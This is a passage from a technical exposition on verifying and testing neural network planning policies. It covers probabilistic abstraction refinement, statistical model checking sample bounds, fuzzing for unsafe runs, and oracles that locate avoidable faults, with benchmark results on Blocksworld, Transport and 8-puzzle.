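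*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) proved that when a policy violates a requirement that the probability of an unsafe outcome be at most some bound, a finite number of paths is always enough to show it. For example, suppose each attempt at a move is unsafe with probability 0.1, succeeds with probability 0.1 and changes nothing with probability 0.8, in which case the policy tries again. The unsafe paths have probabilities 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, which add up to 0.5. The first 11 are enough to exceed a bound of 0.45. The policy meets a requirement of "at most 0.5" but violates "less than 0.5". No finite set of paths can show the second violation, because the probabilities in any finite set add up to less than 0.5.

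Han and colleagues also explained how to find the most probable paths by replacing each probability p with a length, −log p. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding lengths, so the most probable path is the shortest. For example, a path with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has length 1.41 (using natural logarithms), while a path with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has length 1.61, so the three-move path is shorter and more probable. Standard route-finding algorithms can list paths from shortest to longest, and taking them in that order gives the smallest set whose total probability exceeds the bound.

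### Four causes of false alarms

The paths may exceed p_u in the abstraction even though the policy is safe. Vinzent and colleagues distinguish four causes of this.

With only two groups, the abstraction contains a path where the hand successfully lifts one block and then drops another while lifting it. This path has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but no real run can follow it because the hand is already full after the first lift.

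A path may also be possible in the task but impossible under the policy. For example, the task allows the hand to lift block 1, put it back on block 2, and drop it when lifting it again. If the policy always puts block 1 on block 3 instead, this path cannot happen.

Even if each path is possible on its own, the paths may not share a start state in the task. Suppose path A has probability 0.30 and can begin only when block 1 is on block 2, while path B has probability 0.25 and can begin only when block 1 is on block 3. If both start states are in the same group, the abstraction adds the probabilities and gets 0.55, which exceeds a bound of p_u = 0.4. But a real run begins in only one state, so the real maximum is 0.30, which is within the bound.

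Finally, the paths may share a start state in the task but not under the policy. Suppose the task allows both A and B from either of two start states. The policy might make the choices needed for A only when starting from one of them, and those needed for B only when starting from the other. Each path is then possible under the policy, but their probabilities still cannot be added.

The verifier checks for each cause separately and adds different constraints to remove it.

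| Cause of the false alarm | Does the check need the network? | How the verifier refines the groups |
|---|---|---|
| One path is impossible in the task | No | Traces the unsafety condition back along the path |
| One path is impossible under the policy | Yes | Witness splitting, as in the worst-case method |
| The paths share no start state in the task | No | Start witness splitting |
| The paths share no start state under the policy | Yes | Start witness splitting |

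The verifier uses a MaxSMT solver to find the most probability that can come from one start state in the task. An ordinary SMT solver tries to satisfy every constraint, while a MaxSMT solver gives each constraint a weight and looks for the solution that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight. Each path has a constraint that describes the states where it can begin, weighted by the path's probability. For A and B, the total is 0.30. If a path C with probability 0.15 could also begin in A's start state, the total would be 0.45, which is above the bound.

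Start witness splitting separates the start states of different paths. The verifier collects examples of these start states and lists the values of each variable in them. If a variable x has the values 2, 5 and 7, the verifier adds the constraints x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 5. For paths A and B, it would add a constraint on the position of block 1. This puts the two start states in different groups, so the abstraction can no longer add 0.30 and 0.25.

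### The algorithm step by step

For a fixed bound p_u, the verifier works as follows:

1. It finds the adversary and start group with the highest unsafety probability in the current abstraction. If this probability is at most p_u, it reports that the policy is safe.
2. Otherwise, it goes through that adversary's unsafe paths, starting with the most probable, and checks whether the task allows each one. If a path is impossible, the verifier adds constraints and returns to step 1.
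3. When the total probability exceeds p_u, the MaxSMT solver determines how much of it can come from one start state. If this is not more than p_u, the verifier either collects more paths or splits the start group and returns to step 1.
4. When one start state accounts for more than p_u, the verifier takes the paths that can begin there and checks them against the network. It tests whether the policy can follow each path, and then whether it can follow all of them from a common start state. If a test fails, the verifier adds constraints and returns to step 1.
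5. If all the tests succeed, it reports that the policy is unsafe.

This order saves time because the verifier runs the slow checks on the network only if the task's rules don't explain the alarm.

The choice in step 3 depends on the probability of the paths not yet collected. Suppose the bound is 0.4 and the unsafety probability of the abstraction is 0.70. Paths A and B account for 0.55 of this, which leaves 0.15 for the remaining paths. At most 0.30 of the probability of A and B can come from one start state. The remaining paths might all begin there too, which would bring the total to 0.45. This is above the bound, so the verifier has to collect more paths. If the unsafety probability of the abstraction were 0.62, the remaining paths would account for only 0.07, and the total could be at most 0.37. This is below the bound, so the counterexample would be a false alarm and the verifier would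 split the start group.

Hermanns and colleagues proved in 2008 that this reasoning is correct. They also noted that a counterexample can remain undecided for a while, and that collecting more paths reduces the uncertainty.

A loop can produce infinitely many paths, so the verifier stops collecting them once their total probability exceeds p_u and the least probable path has a probability below 1 in 100,000. The probabilities of all unsafe paths from one start group add up to at most 1, so no more than 100,000 paths can be above this threshold. After stopping, the verifier splits the start group, although the counterexample might still be real.

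The whole algorithm terminates, as the worst-case version does, because splitting a start group also separates at least two states. Again, this gives no useful limit on how long a run takes.

### Why an approximate check does not cause wrong verdicts

The last test in step 4 is approximate. An exact test would have to find the subset of paths with the highest total probability that the policy can follow from a single start state, which would require a MaxSMT solver that can handle neural networks. Such solvers are still limited, so the verifier takes the best subset according to the task's rules and tests whether the policy can follow every path in it from a single start state.

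This test can miss a violation. Suppose paths A, B and C have probabilities 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and the task allows all three from one start state. The policy can follow A and B from a common start state, but not all three. The probabilities of A and B add up to 0.55, which is above the bound of 0.4, so the policy is unsafe. But the verifier tests all three paths together, so it misses the violation.

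In this case, the verifier splits the start group and continues instead of reporting the policy as safe, so the missed violation adds time but does not lead to a wrong verdict. It reports "safe" only when the highest probability in the abstraction is at most p_u, and "unsafe" only after finding a real start state from which the policy can follow paths with a total probability above p_u.

### Searching for lower and upper bounds

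An engineer may want to know a policy's probability of an unsafe outcome without choosing a bound, p_u, in advance. Vinzent and colleagues therefore added a search that varies p_u in steps of 0.05 and keeps a lower and an upper bound on that probability. The lower bound is the highest probability the verifier has confirmed for real runs. The upper bound is the lowest of the maximum probabilities computed on the abstractions so far.

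The search begins with a lower bound of 0, an upper bound of 1 and p_u = 0. Suppose the verifier confirms a path with probability 0.1. The lower bound rises to 0.1, and p_u rises in two steps to 0.1. The verifier keeps this path, collects more, and confirms a set with a total probability of 0.19. The lower bound is now 0.19 and p_u is 0.2. The next counterexample is a false alarm, and after the refinement the abstraction has a maximum of 0.23, which becomes the upper bound. The search then stops because the bounds are no more than 0.05 apart. The search can also lower p_u, which matters when p_u starts high and the upper bound falls to p_u or below while the bounds are still more than 0.05 apart.

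The verifier keeps its constraints throughout the search, so it doesn't have to start again for each value of p_u. If time runs out, the bounds it has proved so far are still valid.

A search can finish without showing whether a policy meets a particular bound. For one four-block policy, the search stopped after 18 seconds, when it had narrowed the probability of an unsafe outcome to between 0.37 and 0.41. That interval was narrow enough for the search to stop, but it doesn't show whether the policy meets a bound of 0.4.

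Vinzent and colleagues also tried steps of 0.01 and 0.1, and a search that started from p_u = 1. The running times were similar overall.

### How often the search finished

The search completed 16 of the 32 instances within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In five more, it ended with an interval narrower than 0.3.

| Task | Instances | Completed | Not completed, interval under 0.3 | Not completed, wider interval |
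|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 blocks | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Transport | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The completed runs took between 18 seconds and 10.6 hours. The number of blocks does not predict difficulty well, since the search completed a larger share of the instances with six and eight blocks than of those with four.

Ten of the 16 completed runs ended with a lower bound of at least 0.95 and an upper bound of 1 on the probability of an unsafe outcome. These included eight of the nine completed runs on the six- and eight-block instances. For a policy this unsafe, the verifier only has to confirm enough failures and doesn't need an abstraction precise enough to rule any out.

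It is harder to prove that a policy's risk is limited. The verifier proved an upper bound below 1 for only 9 of the 32 instances, and eight of these were four-block tasks. The other was a six-block task with a cost-ignoring network of 32 neurons per layer, and the proof took almost four hours. The method therefore works on larger tasks mainly when the policy fails often.

Vinzent and colleagues compared the new abstraction with the worst-case version, using the same constraints for both, and found that keeping the probabilities made only a small difference to the computation time. They attribute this to the small number of outcomes per operator. The new version could also reuse the relaxed tests they developed in 2022 to avoid slow solver calls.

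### Checking one bound or searching for all of them

If only one bound matters, the verifier can check it directly. The table compares the two approaches on a four-block task, using a cost-aware network of 32 neurons per layer, with and without an applicability filter. Search times are how long the search took to settle each bound.

| p_u | No filter, one bound (seconds) | No filter, search (seconds) | With filter, one bound (seconds) | With filter, search (seconds) |
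|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 345 | 375 | 901 | 920 |
| 0.05 | 592 | 631 | 903 | 920 |
| 0.1 | 399 | 631 | 906 | 920 |
| 0.2 | 428 | 667 | Not finished | Not finished |
| 0.3 | 805 | 1,145 | Not finished | Not finished |
| 0.5 | 399 | 1,145 | Not finished | 2,056 |

Without the filter, checking p_u = 0.5 directly took 399 seconds, while the search took 1,145 seconds. The policy's unsafety probability is at most 0.28, so a bound of 0.5 leaves a wide margin and a rough abstraction is enough to prove it. The search started at 0 and spent time on smaller bounds first.

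For the other bounds, the search was at most about 1.6 times slower, and it settled all six bounds in a single run. Checking them one at a time would have taken 2,968 seconds in total.

With the filter, the search settled p_u = 0.5 in 2,056 seconds, while the direct check did not finish in 12 hours. The direct check was probably slower because the verifier must collect enough paths to bring their total probability above 0.5 before it checks any of them against the network. The search begins with low bounds, so its first checks need only a few paths, and the constraints from those checks also improve the abstraction for higher bounds.

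### When there are too many paths

On 8 of the 32 instances, the verifier collected more than 10,000 paths at once, and 6 of these runs didn't finish. Vinzent and colleagues gave the exact numbers in the 2025 workshop version. The largest set had 420,997 paths, for a cost-aware six-block policy with 16 neurons per layer. At most 100,000 of these paths can have had a probability of 1 in 100,000 or more, so the verifier was collecting hundreds of thousands of less likely paths to reach the required total probability.

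Suppose a policy makes 20 moves and then always reaches an unsafe state. Each move has a 10% chance of a slip that changes only a cost, and every combination of slips is a separate path. The 94 most probable paths cover half of the probability, but covering 95% takes about 5,800 paths. When runs are long, high bounds therefore take much more computation to test than low ones.

In six instances, the verifier spent more than half its time analysing counterexamples, and it did not finish in five of them. The search failed to finish more often for policies with an applicability filter (9 of 13) than for those without one (7 of 19). Vinzent and colleagues found that filtered policies tend to produce many improbable paths. This is probably because a filtered policy keeps acting where an unfiltered one would choose an impossible action and end the run.

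The stopping threshold of 1 in 100,000 could not limit the largest sets, because it applies only after the total has exceeded p_u, and those sets all arose before that point.

Vinzent and colleagues suggest representing the paths more compactly. Han and colleagues had the same problem with a protocol for choosing a leader in a computer network, where the number of paths needed could grow doubly exponentially with the protocol's size. They used regular expressions, which can describe repetition, so a single expression such as "slip any number of times, then drop the block" covers infinitely many paths. They could also compute an expression's probability directly. In the planning tasks, a verifier would still have to check whether the policy can follow all the paths an expression covers, and Vinzent and colleagues have not yet shown how to do this.

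### Why Transport and most of the puzzles made no progress

All four Transport instances and six of the eight puzzle instances ended with an interval from 0.1 to 1. An interval this wide gives little information about a policy, which could fail in anywhere from one run in ten to every run.

The verifier never collected more than two paths at a time, so the number of paths was not the problem here. Given how the algorithm works, the run plausibly went as follows. The verifier confirmed one unsafe path whose probability was 0.1, so the search raised p_u to 0.1. The search then needed a second path to exceed this bound. The abstraction kept supplying pairs of paths with a total probability above 0.1, but the verifier could not confirm any pair as real. Each attempt led to another refinement until the run reached its limit.

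Analysing counterexamples took at most 4% of the time in nine of the ten instances and 21% in the other. Computing the abstraction and finding its highest unsafety probability therefore took most of the time. For Transport, checking whether the policy could follow individual paths took nearly all of the analysis time.

The upper bound probably stayed at 1 because of loops between groups of states. Suppose a truck loads a second package once, with a 0.1 chance of dropping one, and never takes this risk again. To prove that the probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.1, the verifier must show that the policy cannot return to a state where it takes the same risk. If the groups do not distinguish the states before and after the risky move, the abstraction allows the truck to repeat the move until a drop is practically certain. One such loop keeps the upper bound at 1, however many other false alarms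 the verifier has removed.

The four-block results are consistent with this explanation. In the search without a filter shown above, the verifier settled the bounds 0.3 and 0.5 in the same second, so the upper bound must have fallen from above 0.5 to 0.3 or lower almost at once. For a cost-ignoring network with 64 neurons per layer, the search settled every bound from 0 to 0.5 in the same second, after more than two hours. So an upper bound of 1 when time runs out doesn't show how far the verifier was from a proof.

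Storing paths more compactly would not help with these ten instances, since two paths are already easy to store. The verifier would instead need to find constraints that rule out the repeated risk after fewer refinements, or compute each new abstraction faster.

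## Simulation and targeted testing

For all four Transport policies, the verifier could only narrow the unsafety probability to between 0.1 and 1. Simulating the same policies is much easier. A program runs the policy repeatedly from a start state, draws each outcome at random, and counts how many runs reach an unsafe state. It only has to store the current state, so it can handle large tasks. But the result is an estimate that may be wrong, and it can be an estimate of a different probability from the one in the safety requirement.

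### How many runs an estimate needs

Statistical model checking is simulation with a stated error. The user chooses a margin ε and a small probability δ that the estimate misses the true value by more than this margin. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) uses a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 to derive how many runs are always enough:

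n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40, or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0002. Dividing gives 18,444.4, so the program needs 18,445 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of runs is enough for 10^4 states or 10^45. Making the margin ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 only raises the number to 29,958.

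The formula has to work for any true probability, so its margin is wider than necessary when failures are rare. Suppose 10,000 runs produce no failures. The formula gives a margin of 0.0136, but a direct calculation gives a much lower limit. If each run fails with probability p, all 10,000 succeed with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. With any higher p, this result would be less than 5% likely, so 0.0003 is a 95% upper limit. For n runs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. Supporting a bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure.

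The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Many tools use a normal approximation instead, whose width depends on how much the observed results vary. If no run fails, the results don't vary, and the interval shrinks to a single point. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, present a simulation tool that offers both kinds of interval, and one of their own examples shows the difficulty. For an agent crossing a grid with moving obstacles, the tool reported a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, and it had reached its target precision after 1,000 runs. A clean record over 1,000 runs is still compatible with a collision rate of 0.003. (The same agent reached its goal in only 49% of runs, because it often stood still until time ran out.)

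### Which probability the runs estimate

The unsafety probability is defined for the worst start state, but runs from randomly drawn start states estimate an average over all of them. Suppose a policy for the six-block task, which has 202 start states, always fails from one of them and never from the others. Its average failure rate is 1/202, or about 0.005, while its unsafety probability is 1.

With so few start states, the program can estimate each one separately. At 95% confidence for each estimate, about ten of the 202 could be off by more than the margin. Dividing δ by 202 gives 95% confidence that all the estimates are within the margin, but raises the requirement to 44,986 runs per start state, or about 9.1 million in total. For the 11.7 million start states of the 2022 Transport task, the same calculation gives more than a trillion runs. If the engineer does only 10,000 random runs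 there, the chance that any of them begins in a particular start state is below 0.1%.

Non-determinism causes a similar gap. A simulator needs a probability to draw an outcome, so someone has to supply one wherever the model leaves it open. Several tools, including PRISM, choose uniformly at random (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*). On the bridge with the icy plank, the worst adversary gives an unsafety probability of about 0.84. If the simulator picks the icy or the ordinary step with equal probability, its estimate converges to about 0.79. If the requirement limits the unsafety probability to 0.8, a long enough simulation would pass a policy that fails it.

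The Modest Toolset, a collection of verification programs, can also randomly sample many rules for making the open choices and simulate each one. In *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, Hartmanns and Klauck compare this approach with deep learning and exact model checking. When applied to adversaries, sampling could find a dangerous one but may miss a worse one.

Simulated runs also have to stop at some point, but the unsafety probability covers accidents at any time. The estimate therefore leaves out any accident that would happen after a run stops.

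### Deep statistical model checking on Racetrack

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) applied the method to neural policies in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. They extended a simulator from the Modest Toolset to pass each state to the network and carry out the action the network selects. They tested it on Racetrack with a slippery road, where an action fails with probability 0.2. The worst-case proofs of 2022 had to leave out the slippery road. The model checks the whole path of each move for walls, not just the end point.

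In Racetrack, the network chooses one of nine accelerations, and the outcomes of each have fixed probabilities, so the simulator has no non-determinism to resolve. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their 15 inputs included the distances to the nearest wall in eight directions as well as the state variables. Training gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash. With larger penalties, the policies learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones they learned to crash quickly.

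In their extended 2022 study, Gros and colleagues estimated the crash probability for each cell of the map, with the car starting there at rest. They used ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, and limited each run to 10,000 steps. On the smallest track, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1. On the other two, they exceeded 0.5 over large areas, even though these were the best networks from training. Estimating each cell separately avoids most of the problem with averages, but it does not test starts in which the car is already moving.

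In a stress test, the researchers raised the failure probability from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. They also used an exact model checker to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal under any policy. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line. Elsewhere it did much worse, so its failures were not due to the slippery road alone.

The maps also revealed training faults that did not show up in average reward, the usual measure. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one policy's average reward rose slightly and its probability of reaching the goal rose in most places, but in an area near the start that probability fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line had learned only one way round, so it was useless in the top part of the map.

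The method's computing time depended more on the policy than on the number of states. When Gros and colleagues refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states, the number of runs per cell barely increased. The time per cell grew roughly linearly with the size of the map, because each run took longer. Policies of middling quality took the longest to analyse. A bad policy nearly always crashes and a good one nearly always arrives, so a few runs are enough to estimate either. The scaling study still took 158,377 processing hours, because it covered every cell of every map for several networks.

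PyDSMC does not need a formal model. It works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. Gros and colleagues used it to compare the scores that researchers normally record during training with separate evaluation runs. The training scores mostly lay outside the confidence intervals of the evaluation. On Racetrack and a grid task, the network with the highest training score was clearly worse than the best network from the same training run, so choosing a policy by its training curve may mean choosing the wrong one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues use estimates of this kind during training to direct it towards situations that the policy handles badly.

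### Steering chance towards danger

Most runs in random simulation show only ordinary behaviour. If an accident requires four brake failures in a row, each with probability 0.1, only one run in 10,000 will show it. Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, automatically generates large numbers of test cases and looks for crashes. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), it has become a major focus of research on testing learned policies. Fuzzing usually finds more failures than random testing. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) confirmed this in every case except Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task where both methods did equally well.

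In 2025, Jain and colleagues adapted fuzzing to planning tasks with uncertain outcomes. Their program draws a start state at random and follows the policy, but it chooses the outcome of each action, favoring those that bring the system closer to an unsafe state. It estimates this distance using only the condition that defines unsafe states. For a linear constraint, the distance is how far the left side is from the required value. The program adds the distances for constraints joined by "and" and takes the smallest for those joined by "or".

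Suppose a line ends at location 20, so a truck at location 21 or beyond is unsafe. The truck is at location 14 with speed 4, and the policy brakes. If the brakes work, the truck moves three locations to 17 and its distance from danger is 4. If they fail, it moves four locations to 18 and the distance is 3. The greedy version of the program always picks the failure. A second version picks outcomes at random, weighting each by e^−h, where h is the distance, so it picks the failure with probability 0.73, compared with 0.5 under uniform sampling.

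This distance can be misleading because it ignores speed. A truck standing at location 19 has a distance of 2, while one at location 14 with speed 5 has a distance of 7. The second truck is the one in danger, since it needs ten locations to stop and has only six. To compensate, the program can look ahead by following the policy's possible runs step by step until one state is closer to danger than all the others at the same depth, or until it finds an unsafe state.

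Jain and colleagues ran five configurations 1,000 times each on every instance. The control tasks have no uncertain outcomes, so all configurations behaved identically on them. In all other domains except Blocksworld, the biased searches found many more unsafe runs than uniform sampling. Unlimited lookahead found the most but was by far the slowest.

The fuzzer picks only outcomes the model allows, so every unsafe run it finds is a real run of the policy in the model, and a single such run disproves worst-case safety. If the model has probabilities, multiplying them along the run gives a lower bound on the unsafety probability. This bound may be tiny. For example, a run with four brake failures proves only that the probability is at least 0.0001.

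In Blocksworld, no configuration found an unsafe run. The policies may be safe, or the search may have missed unsafe runs, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Because the fuzzer chose the outcomes with its own bias, the 3/n rule's limit of 0.003 applies only to how often further fuzzing runs of the same kind would find an unsafe run, not to the policies' failure rate.

### Bugs, faults and limited deviations

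Jain and colleagues count unsafe behaviour as a bug only if it was avoidable, following a framework that Steinmetz and colleagues introduced in 2022 for finding plans with needlessly high cost. Other work on testing learned policies for safety usually counts any unsafe behaviour as a bug.

A state is recoverable if some policy can guarantee that the system never becomes unsafe from there, whatever the outcomes of its actions. Any other state is lost, even if it is not itself unsafe. A bug is a recoverable state from which the learned policy can still lead to an unsafe state. A decision is a state together with the action the policy selects there, and it is a fault if it can lead from a recoverable state to a lost one.

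The difference is easiest to see when all outcomes are certain. Suppose a truck starts at rest with 12 locations left before the end of the line. The policy accelerates while more than five locations are left and brakes otherwise.

| Speed | Locations left | Locations needed to stop | Policy's choice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | Accelerate | Bug |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | Accelerate | Bug |
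| 2 | 9 | 1 | Accelerate | Bug |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Accelerate | Bug, and the decision is a fault |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | Brake | Lost |

The next move takes the truck past the end. The policy's last decision, to brake, was right but came too late. Its first three decisions were also harmless, although the states in which it made them count as bugs because the accident follows. Only the acceleration from speed 3 to speed 4 made the accident inevitable. Identifying that decision helps someone repairing the policy far more than a list of four bugs does.

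Jain and colleagues also measure how much of the policy would have to change to avoid a bug. They allow an alternative policy to deviate from the learned one at most r times in any run. In the example, one deviation is enough. If the truck brakes at speed 3, it has speed 2 with four locations left, and the learned policy then brakes to a halt. Every bug in the table is therefore a 1-bug, which a policy with a single deviation per run can avoid.

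The same idea works as a cost calculation. Each deviation costs 1 and an unsafe state costs r + 1. The cost of a state s that is neither unsafe nor a goal is

J(s) = min over actions a of [C(s, a) + max over outcomes s′ of J(s′)],

where C(s, a) is 0 if the learned policy selects a in s and 1 otherwise. A goal state costs 0. Value iteration can compute these costs if it starts with J = 0 everywhere. The alternative policy exists exactly when J(s) ≤ r. For the truck at speed 3, the result is 1.

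### Searching for a safe alternative

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour is a bug. Here it must decide whether a state is recoverable. Jain and colleagues developed a search for this called TarjanSafe, named after Tarjan's algorithm for finding groups of states that can all reach one another.

Take a robot with the following actions, where falling down the stairs is the unsafe state:

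| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Shortcut | Charger or landing |
| Corridor | Detour | Charger |
| Charger | Leave | Corridor |
| Landing | Forward | Stairs |
| Landing | Turn | Charger or stairs |

The learned policy selects "shortcut" in the corridor. To find out whether the corridor is recoverable, TarjanSafe proceeds as follows:

1. It tries "shortcut", which can lead to the charger or the landing, and has to check both.
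2. From the charger, "leave" goes back to the corridor, which the search is still examining. It accepts the charger provisionally, since going round in a circle is safe as long as the corridor is.
3. From the landing, "forward" leads to the stairs, and "turn" may do so. Both actions fail, so the search records the landing as lost.
4. One outcome of "shortcut" is lost, so the search rejects that action and tries "detour". This leads only to the charger, which again leads back to the corridor.
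5. The corridor is where the cycle began, and nothing in the cycle depends on an earlier state. The search can now confirm that the corridor is recoverable.

The learned policy's choice of "shortcut" is therefore a fault. The safe alternative takes the detour every time and circles between the corridor and the charger forever. It deviates from the learned policy on every round and so exceeds any finite limit r on deviations, which makes the corridor a bug but not an r-bug for any finite r.

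The search waits until step 5 for confirmation because recording the charger as safe in step 2 could be wrong. Without the "detour" action, the corridor would be lost, and so would the charger, whose only action leads to the corridor.

Jain and colleagues tested the oracles on up to 1,000 states per instance, taken from the unsafe runs that fuzzing had found. The oracles processed almost all of the states in a fraction of a second. For recoverable states, the search often found a safe cycle quickly by luck. Limiting the number of deviations didn't speed up these proofs, because it ruled out cycles like the robot's and the search had to find a rarer kind of alternative, which often didn't exist. The limit did help with negative answers, but a state with no safe alternative within one deviation may still be recoverable with more.

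TarjanSafe's speed depends on the structure of the task. Schmalz and Jain showed in 2026 that it can examine the same state repeatedly, because it can return to states that have only a provisional answer. They built a graph of d layers with two states each. Every state can lead to either state of the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. The graph has only 2d + 2 states, but the search follows all 2^d paths. With 50 layers, the graph has 102 states and the search follows about 10^15 paths.

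Their alternative, iPI, starts from an arbitrary policy, marks states as lost when every action in them fails, and changes the policy only where it has to. Its worst-case running time grows with the number of states times the number of transitions. On the existing benchmarks it was about as fast as TarjanSafe, and it solved almost all problems within a second, including some with 80 variables. In a new task based on the game Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly round a course and avoid obstacles, it scaled exponentially better for recoverable states. Schmalz and Jain also tried working backwards from the unsafe states, which takes only linear time in theory, but the program ran out of memory at the first step, while listing those states.

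### Which decisions count as faults

Jain and colleagues looked for the faults in an unsafe run by applying the oracle to the run's states from last to first, keeping its results for each state to use in the next check. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the test cases, and in almost all of those it found exactly one.

An unsafe run that begins in a recoverable state must contain a fault, because at some point it passes from recoverable to lost. So in the other 14%, either the run began in a lost state or the search didn't finish. The paper doesn't report how many runs fall into each group. The 86% also applies only to failures that the fuzzer found, in policies that the researchers had mostly chosen because they were unsafe. It suggests that such failures are usually avoidable, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

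"Avoidable" here means that an alternative policy would be safe in the worst case, even if it isn't useful. In driving tasks where every attempt to brake may fail, the fault may therefore be the decision to start driving, however cautiously the policy drives afterwards.

For a requirement with a probability bound, a fault would have to be a decision that raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a tolerated amount. Finding one would require computing that lowest risk before and after each decision, which is harder than the yes-or-no problem that TarjanSafe and iPI solve.

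## What the benchmarks show when policies are compared

An engineer with two networks trained for the same task wants to know which is less likely to reach an unsafe state. If the intervals proved to contain the two networks' probabilities of reaching one don't overlap, the network with the lower interval is safer. Otherwise, either network could be safer.

### The intervals for individual policies

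The table gives the intervals that Vinzent and colleagues proved in 2026 for their Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies. A dagger means the run hit its limit of 12 hours or 4 GB, and a dash means the results don't include that combination. The runs for all four Transport policies (16 or 32 neurons per layer, with and without a filter) stopped before finishing, each with an interval of 0.1–1.

| Task and neurons per layer | Cost-ignoring, no filter | Cost-ignoring, with filter | Cost-aware, no filter | Cost-aware, with filter |
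|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, 16 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.41–0.65† | 0.34–0.36 | 0.34–0.42† |
| 4 blocks, 32 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.19–1† | 0.27–0.28 | 0.17–0.44† |
| 4 blocks, 64 | 0.17–0.19 | – | – | – |
| 6 blocks, 16 | 0.95–1 | 0.95–1 | 0.86–1† | – |
| 6 blocks, 32 | 0.27–0.30 | – | 0.95–1 | 0.95–1 |
| 8 blocks, 16 | 0.95–1 | 0.95–1 | 0.99–1 | – |
| 8 blocks, 32 | 0.95–1 | – | 0.84–1† | – |
| 8-puzzle, 16 | 0.95–1 | – | 0.1–1† | 0.1–1† |
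| 8-puzzle, 32 | 0.1–1† | 0.1–1† | 0.1–1† | 0.1–1† |
| 8-puzzle, 64 | – | 0.95–1 | – | – |

Every lower bound on risk is at least 0.1, so all 32 policies would exceed a risk limit of 0.05. The lowest risk that any policy could achieve on these tasks is unknown, so this doesn't mean that the training was poor.

Almost all the policies for larger Blocksworld tasks are very unsafe. Of the 11 policies for six or eight blocks, eight have an unsafety probability above 0.95, and two more have one of at least 0.84. The exception is the cost-ignoring six-block network with 32 neurons per layer, at 0.27 to 0.30.

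### Network size, costs and the filter

On the four-block task, larger cost-ignoring networks without a filter are safer, and the order of all three is certain because their intervals are disjoint. Two other pairs of disjoint intervals also favour the larger network. For cost-aware four-block policies without a filter, the unsafety probability falls from at least 0.34 with 16 neurons per layer to at most 0.28 with 32. For cost-ignoring six-block policies without a filter, it falls from at least 0.95 to at most 0.30. No pair of intervals shows a larger network to be less safe than a smaller one, but most of the other pairs overlap. A large network can still be unsafe. For example, the puzzle network with 64 neurons per layer has an unsafety probability above 0.95.

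Cost-aware policies are not consistently safer than cost-ignoring ones. With 16 neurons per layer and no filter, the cost-aware four-block policy is slightly safer (at most 0.36, compared with at least 0.37). With 32 neurons on the six-block task, the cost-aware policy is far less safe (at least 0.95, compared with at most 0.30).

The results include 12 networks both with and without the applicability filter, and the two intervals overlap in every pair. However, except in the case of exact ties, adding the filter can provably raise the unsafety probability but never lower it. If the unfiltered network selects a label that can be executed, that label has the largest output, so the filtered policy selects it too. The two policies differ only where the unfiltered one selects an impossible action and its run ends. Every unsafe path of the unfiltered policy is therefore also an unsafe path of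 the filtered one, with the same probability.

This argument narrows some of the intervals in the table. For the cost-aware four-block network with 32 neurons, the verifier proved an interval of 0.17 to 0.44 with the filter. The argument raises the lower bound to 0.27, which is the lower bound without the filter. After 12 hours, the verifier had not determined whether the filtered policy meets a bound of 0.2. It does not, because the same network fails that bound without the filter.

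With the filter on, the results no longer prove that larger networks are safer. For cost-aware four-block policies, the interval with 16 neurons (0.34 to 0.42) lies within the corrected interval with 32 neurons (0.27 to 0.44). Without the filter, some of the larger networks' advantage could come from stalling on impossible actions.

### One trained network per combination

Deep Q-learning usually starts from random weights and learns from randomly simulated runs, so training the same size of network twice can produce two policies with different risks. The intervals compare these particular networks with certainty, but they can't separate the effect of network size from chance in training.

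If size made no difference, three networks would fall into the observed order one time in six. The larger network would do better half the time in each of the other two disjoint pairs, so all three comparisons would agree with probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 4%. This is suggestive, but it includes only the comparisons that the verifier could settle, and only two of the 32 policies have 64 neurons per layer. A researcher could test for a general rule about size by training ten networks of each size from different random starting weights and checking whether networks of different sizes differ more than networks of the same size.

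### Tree ensembles as imitators

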